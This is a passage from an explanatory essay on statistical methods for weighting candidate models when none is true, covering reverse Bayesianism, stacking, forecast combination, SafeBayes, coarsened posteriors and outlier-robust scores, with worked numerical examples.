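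People can also design new hypotheses to fit data they have already seen. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses the classical Bayesian guarantee that forecasts eventually agree with those of the true hypothesis once it is on the list. An endless supply of false hypotheses, each tailored to past data, could keep displacing the true one. The paper's remedy is to give a new hypothesis no credit for fitting old data, by setting its likelihood for past observations equal to the probability the person gave them at the time.

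The stricter rule restores a version of the guarantee but gives up the feature that made the inspector's reasoning attractive. Her five positive results would not count in favour of contaminated strips, and she would have to test the theory on something new, such as a dish known to be clean. That seems a reasonable requirement when new tests are easy to run, but it is a much more serious drawback when no new evidence will ever be available.

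### Revising the old probabilities

Wenmackers and Romeijn's method keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses when a new one arrives. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed the same rule in 2013 and called it *reverse Bayesianism*. If A and B are incompatible hypotheses that a person already had in mind, then

probability of A ÷ probability of B = the same ratio after the new hypothesis arrives

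Suppose an analyst has twelve observations averaging 3.4, so the odds of mean 3 against mean 4 are 3.3 to 1. She then thinks of a candidate with mean 3.5 and gives it the same prior as the others. Its posterior is 0.65, while the posterior of mean 3 falls from 0.77 to 0.27 and that of mean 4 from 0.23 to 0.08. The odds between the old candidates are still 3.3 to 1. Reverse Bayesianism fixes only this ratio, and the new candidate's posterior comes from its prior and likelihood.

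The main objection is that a new possibility can be relevant to the choice between the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine someone who sees their partner entering their best friend's house after claiming to be working late. The person concludes that the two are having an affair, but then another friend suggests that the pair might be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary warm friendship, so the ratio of the two probabilities has changed without any irrationality.

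Such cases also arise in statistics. Suppose the twelve observations are instrument readings, and the candidates are hypotheses about the quantity being measured. The analyst realises that the instrument might read 0.5 too high, and gives this a 50% chance. If the quantity is 3, a faulty instrument would give readings around 3.5, close to the observed average. If it is 4, the readings would be around 4.5, much further from that average. Allowing for the possible fault therefore raises the odds of 3 against 4 from 3.3 to 1 to about 11 to 1, again with no new data.

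A defender could reply that the old hypothesis was "the quantity is 3 and the instrument is accurate", and that the ratio between hypotheses of this kind has not changed. Steele and Stefánsson consider a similar reply and find it ad hoc. The person was asking about the quantity both before and after the change of awareness, and a rule that applies only to redefined hypotheses gives little guidance on that question. They also reject the suggestion that such cases combine a change of awareness, which keeps the ratios, with a separate step of learning, which alters them, because they think nothing would prompt the learning.

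Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the response to a new possibility into two stages. The person first revises the set of possibilities, then extends their beliefs to the new set. Roussos argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second, such as reverse Bayesianism. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) modified reverse Bayesianism so that a discovery can rule out some of the old possibilities. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* examines the standard arguments for Bayesian updating and finds that they support several different rules for growing awareness. It concludes that rationality constrains the response to a new possibility much less than the response to new evidence.

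Steele and Stefánsson suggest that the old ratios should stay the same when the new possibility is irrelevant to the hypotheses being compared. This rule works well for statistical candidates. If the new candidate is simply another alternative, the old likelihoods are unchanged, so the ratios are too. If it reveals an assumption that the old candidates shared, as with the faulty instrument, the analyst has to recalculate their likelihoods.

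### Recent work on unawareness

The source of a new possibility can matter too. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies a principal who offers contracts to an agent, who can point out possible cost levels the principal had not considered. The agent may mention high costs to get a better contract, so if the principal adds the new possibilities and keeps the old ratios, the principal's beliefs could make no sense given the agent's incentives. The paper keeps the old ratios only among the cost levels that the principal cannot rule out after considering why the agent spoke.

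Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, examine agents whose own choices determine what evidence they see. In one example, a tribe prays every morning because it believes that the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises, so what the tribe observes always fits its model. The tribe could discover its error only by skipping the prayer, which it believes would be disastrous.

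In another example, an agent can choose left or right and considers two models. Under one, left succeeds 75 per cent of the time and right 50 per cent. The other reverses these rates. Both directions actually succeed 50 per cent of the time. The agent keeps switching between the models forever, because each run of choices in one direction succeeds less often than the current model predicts, which favours the other model. No single result is impossible under either model, so the agent never discards either. A predictive check on the whole record would expose the problem, because each model predicts a 75 per cent success rate in one direction and the record would show about 50 per cent in both.

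Halpern and colleagues then describe an agent that knows it may be missing something. It gives each action a probability ξ of producing a result that none of its models can explain, and gives the discovery of something unforeseeable a value v\*. The value of an action is then

ξ × v\* + (1 − ξ) × (the action's expected value if no such surprise occurs)

The second term includes the value of later choices. The agent does not need the missing likelihood, because it does not have to specify what the surprise would be. But ξ and v\* are the agent's own guesses, and the model includes no method for arriving at them.

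Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, proposes a way to estimate something similar. He treats unawareness as having the relevant facts but not having worked out what they imply. Let v be the current estimate of how much better one action is than another, and R the expected squared change in that estimate with unlimited further thought. If the person cannot predict the direction of the change, the chance that further thought would reverse the ranking is at most 1 ÷ (1 + v²/R). If the estimate is three times the typical change (√R), this upper limit is 10 per cent.

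West suggests estimating R from how much earlier considerations changed the answer, and assumes that people tend to think of the most important considerations first. He compares this to a chess program that searches longer when its preferred move keeps changing. Pedro Afonso, commenting on the essay, objects that chess programs can rely on such rules because they have been trained on huge numbers of similar games, whereas the future may not resemble the past. West agrees that estimates of R deserve some scepticism. West's bound covers only what a person could work out from facts they already have, so it would not help an analyst whose list is wrong because of something nobody has yet observed.

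## Stacking: choosing weights by predictive score

An analyst who can't get a better model can still choose better weights for the models she has. Stacking chooses the weights that make the mixture itself predict well, whereas BMA's weights do this only by chance. David Wolpert introduced stacking in 1992 for averaging point predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole probability distributions.

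### The procedure

1. Fit each candidate to the data separately.
2. For each data point, find the probability that each candidate would have given it after being fitted to all the other points.
3. Choose weights that maximise the mixture's total log score on these left-out points. No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to 1.
4. Mix the candidates' predictions, each fitted to all the data, using these weights.

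If w is a candidate's weight, step 3 maximises

the sum, over all data points, of ln(the sum, over all candidates, of w × the candidate's probability for that point when fitted without it)

Stacking leaves out the point being scored because a candidate with many adjustable parameters can match almost any data it is fitted to. Its score on those data would exaggerate how well it predicts new points.

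The eight candidates in the running example have no adjustable parameters, so leaving a point out doesn't change their predictions. Suppose one observation is 4.2. The mean-3 candidate gives it a density of 0.194 and the mean-4 candidate 0.391. With weights of 0.62 and 0.38, the mixture gives 0.269, which scores ln 0.269 = −1.31. Stacking chooses the weights that maximize the sum of these scores over the whole sample.

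A candidate can earn weight without a good score of its own, provided it does well on the points where the rest of the mixture does badly. Shifting a little weight towards a candidate raises the total score if the ratio

the candidate's probability for a point ÷ the mixture's probability for that point

averages more than 1 over the data. At the best weights, this average is exactly 1 for every candidate in the mixture and at most 1 for every candidate left out.

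### Avoiding the refits

Carrying out step 2 directly with 20 candidates and 1,000 data points would require 20,000 separate fits. Yao and colleagues approximate it with Pareto-smoothed importance sampling, which needs only one fit per candidate.

Software for Bayesian models usually represents a posterior by a few thousand random draws of the parameter values. Removing one data point from the posterior amounts to dividing by the probability that the parameters gave to that point. So the analyst keeps the draws she already has and reweights each by

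1 ÷ (the probability of the left-out point under that draw)

Draws that gave the left-out point a low probability now count for more, as they would if the point had never been in the data. The candidate's probability for that point is then the weighted average of the probabilities the draws give it.

Unusual data points cause trouble because a few draws may give such a point a tiny probability, and the enormous weights of those draws then dominate the average. The method therefore fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for heavy tails, to the largest 20 per cent of the weights and replaces them with smoother values from the curve. The fit also yields a number, k̂, that measures how heavy the tail is. When k̂ exceeds 0.7 for a data point, the approximation is unreliable there, and Yao and colleagues refit the candidate without that point.

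### The running example

With plenty of data, stacking puts about 0.62 of the weight on mean 3 and 0.38 on mean 4. The other six candidates get no weight. The average ratio described above is about 0.86 for mean 2 and 0.84 for mean 5, so giving either of them any weight would lower the score.

| Forecast | KL divergence from the truth | Chance that the next value exceeds 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (mean 3.4) | 0 | 0.055 |
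| Stacking (0.62 on mean 3, 0.38 on mean 4) | 0.011 | 0.074 |
| Equal weights on means 3 and 4 | 0.016 | 0.091 |
| BMA with plenty of data | 0.080 | 0.023 |
| Equal weights on all eight candidates | 0.68 | 0.44 |

Stacking removes most of BMA's loss, and an analyst who uses it buys the precaution, which costs 4 and is worth buying whenever the chance exceeds 0.04. But the stacked forecast is still too high. If the precaution cost 6, it would be worth buying only when the chance exceeded 0.06, and the forecast would lead her to waste money on it.

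She could avoid this error by changing the score, which Yao and colleagues note can depend on the application. If she only cares whether a value exceeds 5, she can score the mixture on that yes-or-no question alone, and with enough data her forecast then approaches the correct 0.055. But this score discards most of the information in each observation. With 100 observations, the standard error of this forecast is about 0.023, against about 0.016 for ordinary stacking of means 3 and 4, so the tailored score is better only in fairly large samples.

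Scoring only the average is riskier. The original form of stacking minimises the squared error of a single best guess, and many mixtures do that equally well. Weights of 0.66 on mean 1 and 0.34 on mean 8 give the correct average of 3.4, but they also imply a 0.34 chance of exceeding 5. For this reason, stacking of averages produced broad, oddly shaped distributions in Yao and colleagues' simulations, even though its best guesses were sound.

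### How it compares in simulations

Yao and colleagues ran this example 500 times with samples of up to 200 observations. Stacking of distributions had a better log score than BMA except in extremely small samples. They also added extra copies of the mean-4 candidate, which distorts BMA's weights. Stacking's predictions did not change apart from numerical noise, because the copies add no new mixtures and the best mixture stays the same.

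A vague prior can cut a candidate's BMA weight a hundredfold, but it has little effect on the stacking weight because it hardly changes the candidate's forecast for a left-out point.

Their second experiment used regressions in which 15 predictors each affected the outcome and together accounted for four fifths of its variance. In the M-open version, each of 15 candidate models used only one predictor, so every candidate was wrong. Stacking did better than the six alternatives, which included BMA and several ways of picking one model, at nearly all sample sizes from 5 to 200.

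In the M-closed version, the first candidate used one predictor, the second used two, and so on up to the full model, which was correct. With large samples, stacking put nearly all its weight on the correct model. BMA did much worse, although it was designed for this case. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the priors on the regression coefficients. BMA is optimal on average over problems drawn from those priors, but it may not be optimal for one particular set of coefficients.

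Stacking was unstable in the smallest samples of the M-closed version. The leave-one-out scores are themselves estimates, and Yao and colleagues found them poor when a candidate had fewer than about five observations per parameter. By that rule, a regression with 15 coefficients needs at least 75 observations before its score is reasonably reliable.

An earlier comparison by Clarke was less one-sided. In three M-open regression problems, BMA had errors of 0.56, 0.56 and 0.54, while stacking had errors of 0.45, 0.38 and 0.57. In a fourth problem, where the true model was on the list, BMA's error was 0.030 and stacking's was 0.043. Clarke thought stacking lost the third problem because the effects missing from the candidates acted like extra noise there rather than a systematic bias. Averaging can't remove noise, but it can correct a bias if the candidates err in different directions.

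Minka's remedy for BMA, described earlier, was to treat the mixture as the model and infer the weights and all the candidates' parameters together. Yao and colleagues tried this with three regressions and sample sizes from 4 to 50. The joint model took about 30 times as long to run and predicted worse than stacking in every case. It has to estimate more at once, which hurts most when data are scarce.

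### Le and Clarke's justification

Stacking began as a practical device, and Le and Clarke supplied a Bayesian argument for it. A Bayesian facing a choice of weights would pick those with the lowest expected loss on the next observation. Le and Clarke prove that, under certain conditions, as the data accumulate,

average loss on left-out points − expected loss on the next observation → 0

They prove this for squared error, absolute error and the log score. So minimising the first quantity, which anyone can compute, is equivalent in the long run to minimising the second.

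Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024), in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators*, point out that the expectation in this limit is taken under the analyst's own predictive distribution, not the distribution that produces the data. Le and Clarke build that predictive distribution from the candidates. If all the candidates are wrong, the theorem shows only that stacking agrees with the analyst's beliefs.

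Zulj and colleagues therefore prove a result under the true distribution, for Bayesian linear regressions. They assume that the outcome depends on infinitely many factors, so no candidate can include them all, and show that

loss with the stacking weights ÷ loss with the best possible weights → 1

It follows that no single candidate beats the stack in the long run. There is also an argument that a similar result holds for logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes. Both arguments need a true distribution to exist, even if nobody can write it down.

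### Weights that depend on the case

Ordinary stacking uses the same weights everywhere, but one model may predict better in rural districts and another in cities. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) lets the weights vary with the features of each case. Separate estimates for every group would be unreliable in groups with few data, so the method pulls each group's weights towards the overall average, more strongly for groups with less data.

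They tested this on polls for the 2016 US presidential election, using eight candidate models and weights that differed by state. Each week they forecast the next week's polls. Hierarchical stacking scored best, followed by ordinary stacking, then weights fitted separately for each state, and then selecting a single model. The advantage was largest early in the year, when there were few polls, and shrank as more polls arrived and the models' predictions became more similar.

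The same paper interprets a candidate's stacking weight, when every candidate is false, as approximately the proportion of cases in which that candidate predicts best. This interpretation holds if the candidates' predictions differ sharply, but those in the running example overlap too much. Of the eight candidates, mean 3 gives the highest density to about 36 per cent of observations, yet it receives 62 per cent of the weight.

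### Stacking models written by a language model

In a recent method called Large Language Bayes, a language model reads a plain-language description of a problem and writes many candidate statistical models for it as programs. The method fits each program to the data and combines the results by BMA. There is no reason to expect any of the programs to be correct.

Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, replaced BMA with a form of stacking. They predicted US counties' expected yearly losses from hurricanes, inland flooding and wildfires. For each hazard, the language model wrote 250 programs, and the researchers kept those that ran properly. They fitted these programs to 20 counties and tested the combined forecast on 10 others.

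| Task | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | Log score, BMA | Log score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759 and 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588 and 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666 and 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

BMA can give one program nearly all the weight on the basis of very little data. Here it did so with data from only twenty counties, and for hurricanes, stacking gave almost no weight to the program that BMA had favored.

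The scores show no gain in prediction from stacking. It did slightly worse on one task, slightly better on another and the same on the third, and ten test counties are too few for these differences to be meaningful. The identical flood scores suggest that the two programs sharing the weight made nearly the same predictions. The researchers removed only programs with identical code, so two versions of one model could both remain. If that happened, stacking split the weight between two versions of the same hypothesis, and the forecast is no less certain than before.

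The flood and wildfire scores are also very low. Even divided among ten counties, a score of −370 averages −37 per county, which is a density below 10⁻¹⁵. Some counties must have had losses far outside what the leading programs allowed for, and reweighting did not help. A predictive check would probably have been more informative than a new set of weights.

Bhide and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show that the spread-out weights reflect the real uncertainty. Unlike plain stacking, their method also adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards BMA's, and it replaces the leave-one-out scores with approximate lower bounds. The study therefore gives a reason to distrust BMA's certainty about machine-written models, but little evidence about how well stacking works on them.

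### Mixtures that do not contain the truth

Stacking finds the best mixture of its candidates, but even that mixture may predict poorly. If the true mean in the running example were 10, all the weight would go to the candidate with mean 8, and the loss would be 2 per observation no matter how much data we had.

The limit also applies when the truth lies between the candidates, since mixing candidates with means 3 and 4 makes the variance too large. A predictive check can detect the excess. After 400 observations, a sample variance of 1 would be about 2.7 standard errors below the stacked mixture's variance of 1.24.

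The problem is more serious in the 15-predictor regression. The true outcome adds up the effects of all the predictors, while a mixture of single-predictor models amounts to picking one predictor at random and ignoring the others. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that stacking of distributions cannot recover the truth in this case, but they expect it to come close if the list of candidates is long enough.

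Le and Clarke show that combined best guesses are easier to correct than combined distributions. Suppose an outcome depends on two unrelated predictors and each candidate uses one of them. If the weights must add up to 1, each comes out at one half, and the combined prediction is half the size it should be. Without that constraint, both weights become 1 and the prediction is right. Le and Clarke recommend dropping the constraint and allowing negative weights too. This isn't an option when mixing probabilities, because the results might be negative or fail to add up to 1.

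### Outcomes that resemble the future

The weights depend on the outcomes used to score them, so they can produce poor forecasts if later outcomes follow a different distribution. If the true mean in the running example moved from 3.4 to 4.2 after the analyst had set her weights, the chance of exceeding 5 would rise to 0.21, but her forecast would stay at 0.074.

A change in the mix of cases can also make the weights wrong. Weights learned mainly from city households may not suit a population that lives mostly in villages, even if each model performs as well as before within each group. Hierarchical stacking handles this change because it estimates weights for each kind of case, but it still needs the relation between the features and the outcome to stay the same.

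When data arrive over time, leaving out one point and fitting a model to the rest can mean predicting that point from later data. The election study therefore scored each model only on polls that came after the data it was fitted to, and based the weights on the most recent four weeks.

Some questions have no scored outcomes at all, which is why nobody can stack models of when advanced AI will arrive.

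### When equal weights win

Economists have combined forecasts since the 1960s and have repeatedly found that a simple average does as well as or better than carefully estimated weights. They call this the *forecast combination puzzle*. Steel reports that James Stock and Mark Watson compared many weighting schemes in 2004 and found that the best were often those that adapted little or not at all to the data.

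*The Simulacrum* (2026) trained a neural network to combine two standard families of forecasting methods and compared it with an equal-weight average of the two on a large public archive of time series. The trained combination beat the equal-weight average in only about 49 to 59 per cent of cases, depending on the data set, but it beat each family used alone on almost every data set.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the result to error in estimating the weights. Equal weights are slightly wrong but never vary, whereas estimated weights vary from sample to sample. For two forecasts, *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the extra variance as

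variance of the estimated weight × variance of the difference between the forecasts

If the weight has a standard error of 0.2 and the difference between the forecasts has a standard deviation of 2, the variance of the combined forecast rises by 0.04 × 4 = 0.16.

In the running example, suppose the analyst has narrowed her list to means 3 and 4. Equal weights lose 0.016 per observation and the best weights lose 0.011, so perfect weighting would reduce her loss by only 0.005. Her estimate of the weight on mean 4 has a standard error of about 1.2/√n, where n is the number of observations, and this error adds about 1/(2n) to her loss per forecast on average. The added loss equals the reduction at roughly 100 observations. With fewer, she would do better to use equal weights.

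This advice applies only if she has narrowed the list first. Equal weights on all eight candidates lose 0.68 per observation, far more than any plausible error in estimating the weights would lose. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) found a similar combination of selection and averaging effective for probability forecasts from 18 forecasters in a European Central Bank survey. The best equal-weight average of at most four forecasters had a log score about 15 per cent better than the median forecaster's and 7 per cent better than that of the forecaster who turned out to be best.

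Not everyone accepts Smith and Wallis's explanation. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that it works only if the possible gain from better weights is small. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that, to a first approximation, all the sampling uncertainty in a combination's performance comes from fitting the candidates, not from estimating the weights. The two claims conflict less than they seem to. The score is flat at its peak, so a small error in the weights lowers it very little, as the 1/(2n) above illustrates. This is not true of errors in the candidates' own parameters, because the analyst chose those parameters to suit each candidate rather than the mixture.

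The 2023 paper also finds that it can take a large sample to show that optimal weights beat equal ones, even when the two sets of weights differ greatly. It recommends estimating parameters and weights together, which removes the puzzle in its simulations once the sample is large enough. Yao and colleagues found that the joint mixture model did worse than stacking with 50 observations or fewer, which suggests that joint estimation also needs plenty of data.

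### Newer weighting rules

Several papers from 2026 adapt stacking to harder conditions. Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, aims at small samples. He starts from each model's *optimism*, meaning the amount by which its log score on the data it was fitted to exceeds its score on new data. The rule has three steps:

1. Estimate each model's optimism, for example by fitting it to four fifths of the data and scoring it on the rest, five times over.
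2. Give each model a starting weight proportional to e^(−optimism), so that models prone to overfitting start low.
3. Choose final weights that maximise the mixture's total log score on all the data minus the KL divergence of the final weights from the starting ones.

With little data, the divergence term dominates and keeps the weights near their starting values. As data accumulate, the score term grows and the rule approaches stacking.

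Vassend compared his rule with stacking and four other methods on 12 public data sets, combining six kinds of machine-learning model each time. His rule came first, or tied for first, on nine. The average log loss was 0.337 for his rule and 0.341 for stacking. The gap was widest on the smallest set, with 65 patients, where his rule's loss was 0.270 and stacking's was 0.287. On the largest set, with about 30,000 people, stacking did better than his rule, at 0.321 against 0.326. A method that was not restricted to weighted averages did better still, at 0.312.

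Other work deals with data that arrive over time. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) applies stacking to measurements spread over space and time. In simulations that left the true model off the list of candidates, its errors were more variable but broadly comparable with those when the true model was included. This is a mild form of the M-open problem, because the true model belonged to the same family as the candidates. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination* covers forecasts whose outcomes become known only several periods later, and updates its weights as each result comes in.

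## Robust Bayes: weakening or changing the update

Stacking replaces Bayes' rule with a procedure that chooses the weights by their score. An analyst who wants to keep a prior and a posterior can alter the rule instead. The methods below change how the data affect the weights, although statisticians have long used "robust Bayes" for analyses that vary the prior over a set.

They start from a reading of Bayes' rule that does not require any candidate to be true. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, treat updating as a choice. Of all the ways to spread weight over the candidates, the analyst picks the one that minimises

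the weighted average of the candidates' total log losses on the data + the KL divergence of the new weights from the prior

The divergence here measures how far the weights have moved. After three heads, keeping equal weights on the coins with chances of heads of 0.5 and 0.8 gives a log loss of 1.37 and a divergence of zero, for a total of 1.37. Moving all the weight to the 0.8 coin gives a log loss of 0.67 and a divergence of 0.69, for a total of 1.36. The minimum total is 1.14, at the weights Bayes' rule gives, 0.20 and 0.80.

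Jewson explains that this choice of divergence makes the update coherent, meaning the analyst gets the same weights whether she processes the data all at once or in batches. The posterior then remains valid even if the model is false, provided one agrees that this sum is the right thing to minimise.

Someone who does not agree can change how much the data count, or replace the log loss with another loss. Both changes fit one formula, the *generalised posterior*:

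new weight of a candidate ∝ its prior × e^(−η × its total loss on the data)

The number η is the *learning rate*. With log loss and η = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. With η = 0, the weights stay equal to the prior. With log loss and η between 0 and 1, the formula raises each candidate's likelihood to the power η.

### A smaller learning rate

A fixed rate delays the collapse onto one candidate but does not prevent it. In the running example, a rate of 0.1 makes each observation count as a tenth of one, so the log odds of mean 3 against mean 4 grow by 0.01 per observation on average instead of 0.1. After 50 observations they reach 0.5, instead of the 5 under ordinary BMA, but after 1,000 they reach 10, which is odds of 22,000 to 1. The forecast probability of exceeding 5 falls from 0.074 at 50 observations to 0.023 at 1,000.

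A fixed rate is more useful for correcting intervals of the wrong width. In the earlier measurement example, where the errors were twice as large as the analyst assumed, a rate of 0.25 doubles the width of her interval and restores the 95 per cent coverage, however many measurements she takes. If the errors had been half as large as she assumed, she would have needed a rate of 4. Jewson notes that when a model has several parameters, a single rate generally cannot correct the intervals for all of them.

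### A posterior that moves to ever larger models

In the running example, BMA at least converges on the best candidate. But in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen simulated a regression in which the posterior moved towards worse candidates as data arrived.

Each simulated observation has 50 predictors and an outcome. With probability 1/2, all of these values are exactly 0. Otherwise, the predictors are independent standard normal draws, and the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four predictors, plus noise with variance 0.05.

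The candidates are 51 linear models, which use the first 0, 1, 2 and so on up to all 50 predictors. The only false assumption in these models is that the noise has the same variance for every observation. The model with four predictors can describe the average outcome correctly and contains the distribution closest to the truth in KL divergence. The prior favours small models.

Ordinary Bayesian averaging nevertheless shifted its weight to models with more and more predictors. According to the longer 2014 version of the paper, its squared error was about three times that of the best candidate until about 100 observations, and it overstated its own accuracy. In a variant where the true average outcome was always 0 and the candidates were polynomials, the most probable model after 50 observations had about 50 terms. The posterior recovered only in very large samples, and recovery took much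 longer when 100 predictors were available. Standard model selection criteria, including several forms of cross-validation, also did badly.

The theorems cited earlier, under which a posterior concentrates near the smallest KL divergence, rely on conditions that this problem appears to violate, because a mixture of large models can imitate the uneven noise that no single candidate allows for. When every predictor is 0, the coefficients make no difference, so the large models' forecasts agree and the mixture's forecast is very narrow. Elsewhere their forecasts differ and the mixture's is wider. The mixture therefore scores extremely well on the half of the data that are exactly 0, which more than makes up for its poor forecasts of the rest.

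By about 90 observations, the mixture's total log score was more than 30 points above that of the best single candidate, which Grünwald and van Ommen call *hypercompression*. If the prior and the models were right, a lead of K points over the true candidate would have a probability of at most e^(−K), which for 30 points is about one in ten trillion. The mixture had an excellent log score even though its weight was on bad models. As the 2014 version of the paper says, anyone who cares only about the log score should keep ordinary Bayes here. The bad weights are a problem for someone who wants to know the average outcome for given predictors, or which predictors matter.

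### How SafeBayes picks the rate

Grünwald's remedy, *SafeBayes*, chooses the learning rate from the data:

1. List some possible rates. The experiment used 25, from 1 down to 1/256, each about four fifths of the one before.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the generalised posterior from the earlier ones.
3. Record the log loss of every candidate on the new observation, and average these losses using the current weights.
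4. Add up the averages over the whole sample, and choose the rate with the lowest total.

Step 3 averages the candidates' losses rather than taking the loss of their averaged forecast, which matters because a mixture can score better than its members. The 60–40 mixture of means 3 and 4 loses 0.011 per observation, but the average of the two candidates' own losses, with the same weights, is 0.12. Hypercompression cannot lower this average, so a low total means that the weight is on good candidates. Choosing the rate by the mixture's own log loss, as a Bayesian would naturally do, tends to give a rate near 1, which does not fix the problem.

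SafeBayes chose learning rates consistently below 1 in the main experiment, and about 0.4 in the polynomial variant with 100 observations. It quickly found the right number of predictors, though it needed about twice as many observations as it did with correct models, as one would expect when half the data carry almost no information. With correct models, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

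Grünwald and van Ommen also explain why a small enough rate works. For each candidate, they define an artificial distribution:

the true density × (the candidate's density ÷ the best candidate's density)^η

The ratio is 1 for the best candidate, so its artificial distribution is the true distribution. Ordinary Bayes applied to the artificial distributions gives the same weights as generalised Bayes applied to the original candidates. This makes the problem M-closed, so the usual convergence guarantees apply. The construction works only if every artificial distribution has a total probability of at most 1, which limits η. For means 4 and 3 in the running example, the total is e^(−0.1η + η²/2), so η must be 0.2 or less.

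Even at a rate of 0.2, the weight in that example ends up on the candidate with mean 3, and the forecast ends up at 0.023. SafeBayes looks for the best single candidate, so it suits an analyst who wants the right regression line but doesn't help one whose best forecast is a mixture.

The paper calls its set-up "evilly chosen", but the effect is smaller and still present when the easy points vary a little and lie elsewhere. The paper also cites work by Rianne de Heide in which SafeBayes substantially outperformed ordinary Bayes on several real data sets.

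### Conditioning on data near those observed

A rate that falls as the sample grows can stop the collapse altogether. Miller and Dunson (2015) derive such a rate in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* by changing what the analyst conditions on. They suppose that one of the candidates produced idealised data, which small errors of an unknown kind then turned into the data she has. She therefore assesses each candidate by the probability that it would produce data *close* to hers, because no candidate produced exactly those data.

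They measure closeness by KL divergence. The analyst rarely knows how large the errors are, so the permitted distance has a prior of its own, an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The resulting *coarsened posterior* is approximately a generalised posterior with log loss and the rate

η = 1 ÷ (1 + n/α)

where n is the number of observations. Multiplying by n gives the effective sample size, nα ÷ (n + α). This is close to n when the sample is small, and it never exceeds α.

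| Observations (averaging 3.4) | Ordinary BMA | Fixed rate of 0.1 | Coarsened, α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.039 | 0.096 | 0.059 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 0.074 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.059 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.040 |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.039 |

The table gives each method's forecast probability that the next value exceeds 5. The true probability is 0.055. With a cap of 20, the odds of mean 3 against mean 4 level off at 7.4 to 1, and the forecast levels off at 0.039.

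The cap also reduces the effect of unlucky samples. After 50 observations, the probability that the mean-4 candidate has more than 99 per cent of the weight falls from about 9 per cent without the cap to about 0.1 per cent with it. For the fair coin with candidates of 0.4 and 0.6, ordinary posteriors put nearly all the weight on one candidate at random, whereas the capped weights settle at one half each.

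The analyst has to choose α from a guess about how wrong her candidates are. A cap of 20 corresponds to an expected divergence of 1/20, or 0.05. The best candidate's actual divergence is 0.08, which would give a cap of 12.5 and a long-run forecast of 0.053. That forecast is almost exactly right, but partly by luck, because the method isn't designed to make this forecast accurate. The choice of α can change her decision. The precaution from earlier is worth buying when the chance exceeds 0.04, so with plenty of data she would buy it with a cap of 19 but not with a cap of 20.

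Choosing α is easier when the analyst can say how large an error she wants to ignore. Miller and Dunson's example is a test of whether a success rate is exactly one half, in a laboratory where sloppy procedure might shift the observed rate by about 0.02. Allowing for a shift of that size gives α = 1,250. If the observed rate is really 0.51, the ordinary posterior eventually rejects one half, while the coarsened posterior continues to favour it. If the rate is 0.56, the shift is larger than sloppiness would explain, and the coarsened posterior rejects one half too.

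They also tried to count the groups in data from two slightly lopsided clusters, using a model that assumed symmetric ones. As data accumulated, the ordinary posterior favoured more and more groups, because several symmetric clusters combined can approximate a lopsided one, while the coarsened posterior settled on two.

Miller and Dunson acknowledge that the main drawback is that the posterior can stay too spread out if the candidates are better than expected. This would matter little in the running example. If the true mean were exactly 3, the odds against mean 4 would still reach 22,000 to 1 under a cap of 20.

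### Losses that limit the pull of outliers

A smaller rate shrinks the influence of all observations equally, but sometimes only a few of them cause the problem. Log loss has no upper limit, so a candidate that gives one recorded value a tiny probability receives a very large penalty. Suppose the analyst in the running example has twenty values averaging 3.4, and then someone types 34 in place of 3.4. That entry moves nearly all the weight to the mean-5 candidate, and the forecast probability of exceeding 5 rises to 0.50.

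The *beta-divergence* leads to a score without this weakness. Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, write it as

score = p^(β−1) ÷ (β − 1) − (1/β) × the integral of the candidate's density raised to the power β

where p is the density the candidate gave to the observed value. As β approaches 1, this becomes the log score, apart from a constant. When β is above 1, the first term falls only to 0 as p falls to 0, so no single value can cost a candidate more than a fixed amount. The integral is the same for all eight candidates in the running example, because they have the same shape. With β = 2, the comparison between two of them reduces to the difference in density.

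| Observed value | Change in log odds of mean 3 against mean 4, log score | The same, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | +0.1 | +0.035 |
| 5 | −1.5 | −0.188 |
| 7 | −3.5 | −0.004 |
| 34 | −30.5 | 0 |

A value of 5 still favours mean 4 under the new score, but a value of 34 has no effect at all.

Changing the score also slows learning. With β = 2, an observation adds an average of 0.013 to the log odds of mean 3 against mean 4, compared with 0.1 under the log score. Jewson points out that multiplying a loss by a constant leaves its target unchanged but alters how concentrated the posterior is, so the analyst has to calibrate the scale. Here she would need a learning rate of about 7.6 to match the original speed, and the weight would still end up on a single candidate.

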